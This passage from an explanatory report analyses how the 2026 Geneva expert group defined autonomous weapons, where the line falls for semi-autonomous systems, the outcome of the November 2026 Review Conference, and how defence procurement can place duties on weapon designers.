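Design also determines which weapons the report covers. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June 2026 draft as characterising an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target". The September wording was "is capable of" rather than "can". In den Bosch stated for the record that these words govern the whole definition, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

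A maker therefore cannot exempt a weapon from the definition by marketing it as supervised or purely defensive. On this reading, a Patriot battery would apparently count even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode, because it can fire by itself. That seems sensible after the F/A-18 shooting, in which an order to make the launchers ready was enough for the system to fire. The definition also gives designers some influence over their product's legal status, since they could remove the automatic mode.

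The Geneva definition does not cover a system that attacks only a formation people have already chosen, and the American directive has a similar exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, which includes some missiles that need no guidance after launch. Under both rules, a missile could fall on either side of the line if it has one mode for attacking a chosen formation and another for searching an area. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability suggests that the searching mode would bring the missile within the Geneva definition.

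Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This interpretation does not bind other states, but several had said much the same about constant control earlier in the week, so a future agreement that required continuous supervision of every autonomous weapon would face strong opposition. The ICRC's proposal to require human control over a weapon's effects would have a better chance, though states would still have to agree on what designers must do to make this possible.

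### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But the members decide by consensus, so a majority could not start negotiations over other members' objections.

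Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the proposal failed and that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States. Delegates agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

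According to Anews, the new mandate gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. It wants a binding agreement that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts both the development and the use of the rest, so the text would again cover designers. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. If the next group also works by consensus, Russia could again block a clause on design.

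Defence ministries can impose duties on designers without waiting for the group. The UN disarmament office's programme for the March 2026 session (UNODA, 2026) included a SIPRI briefing on how states buy military AI. SIPRI described procurement as the phase when officials conduct legal reviews, check that a system works as it should and specify how people and machines will interact. A ministry that wants officers to be able to shorten the munition's flight and exclude a type of radar can require both features in the contract, and refuse delivery if the munition lacks them.
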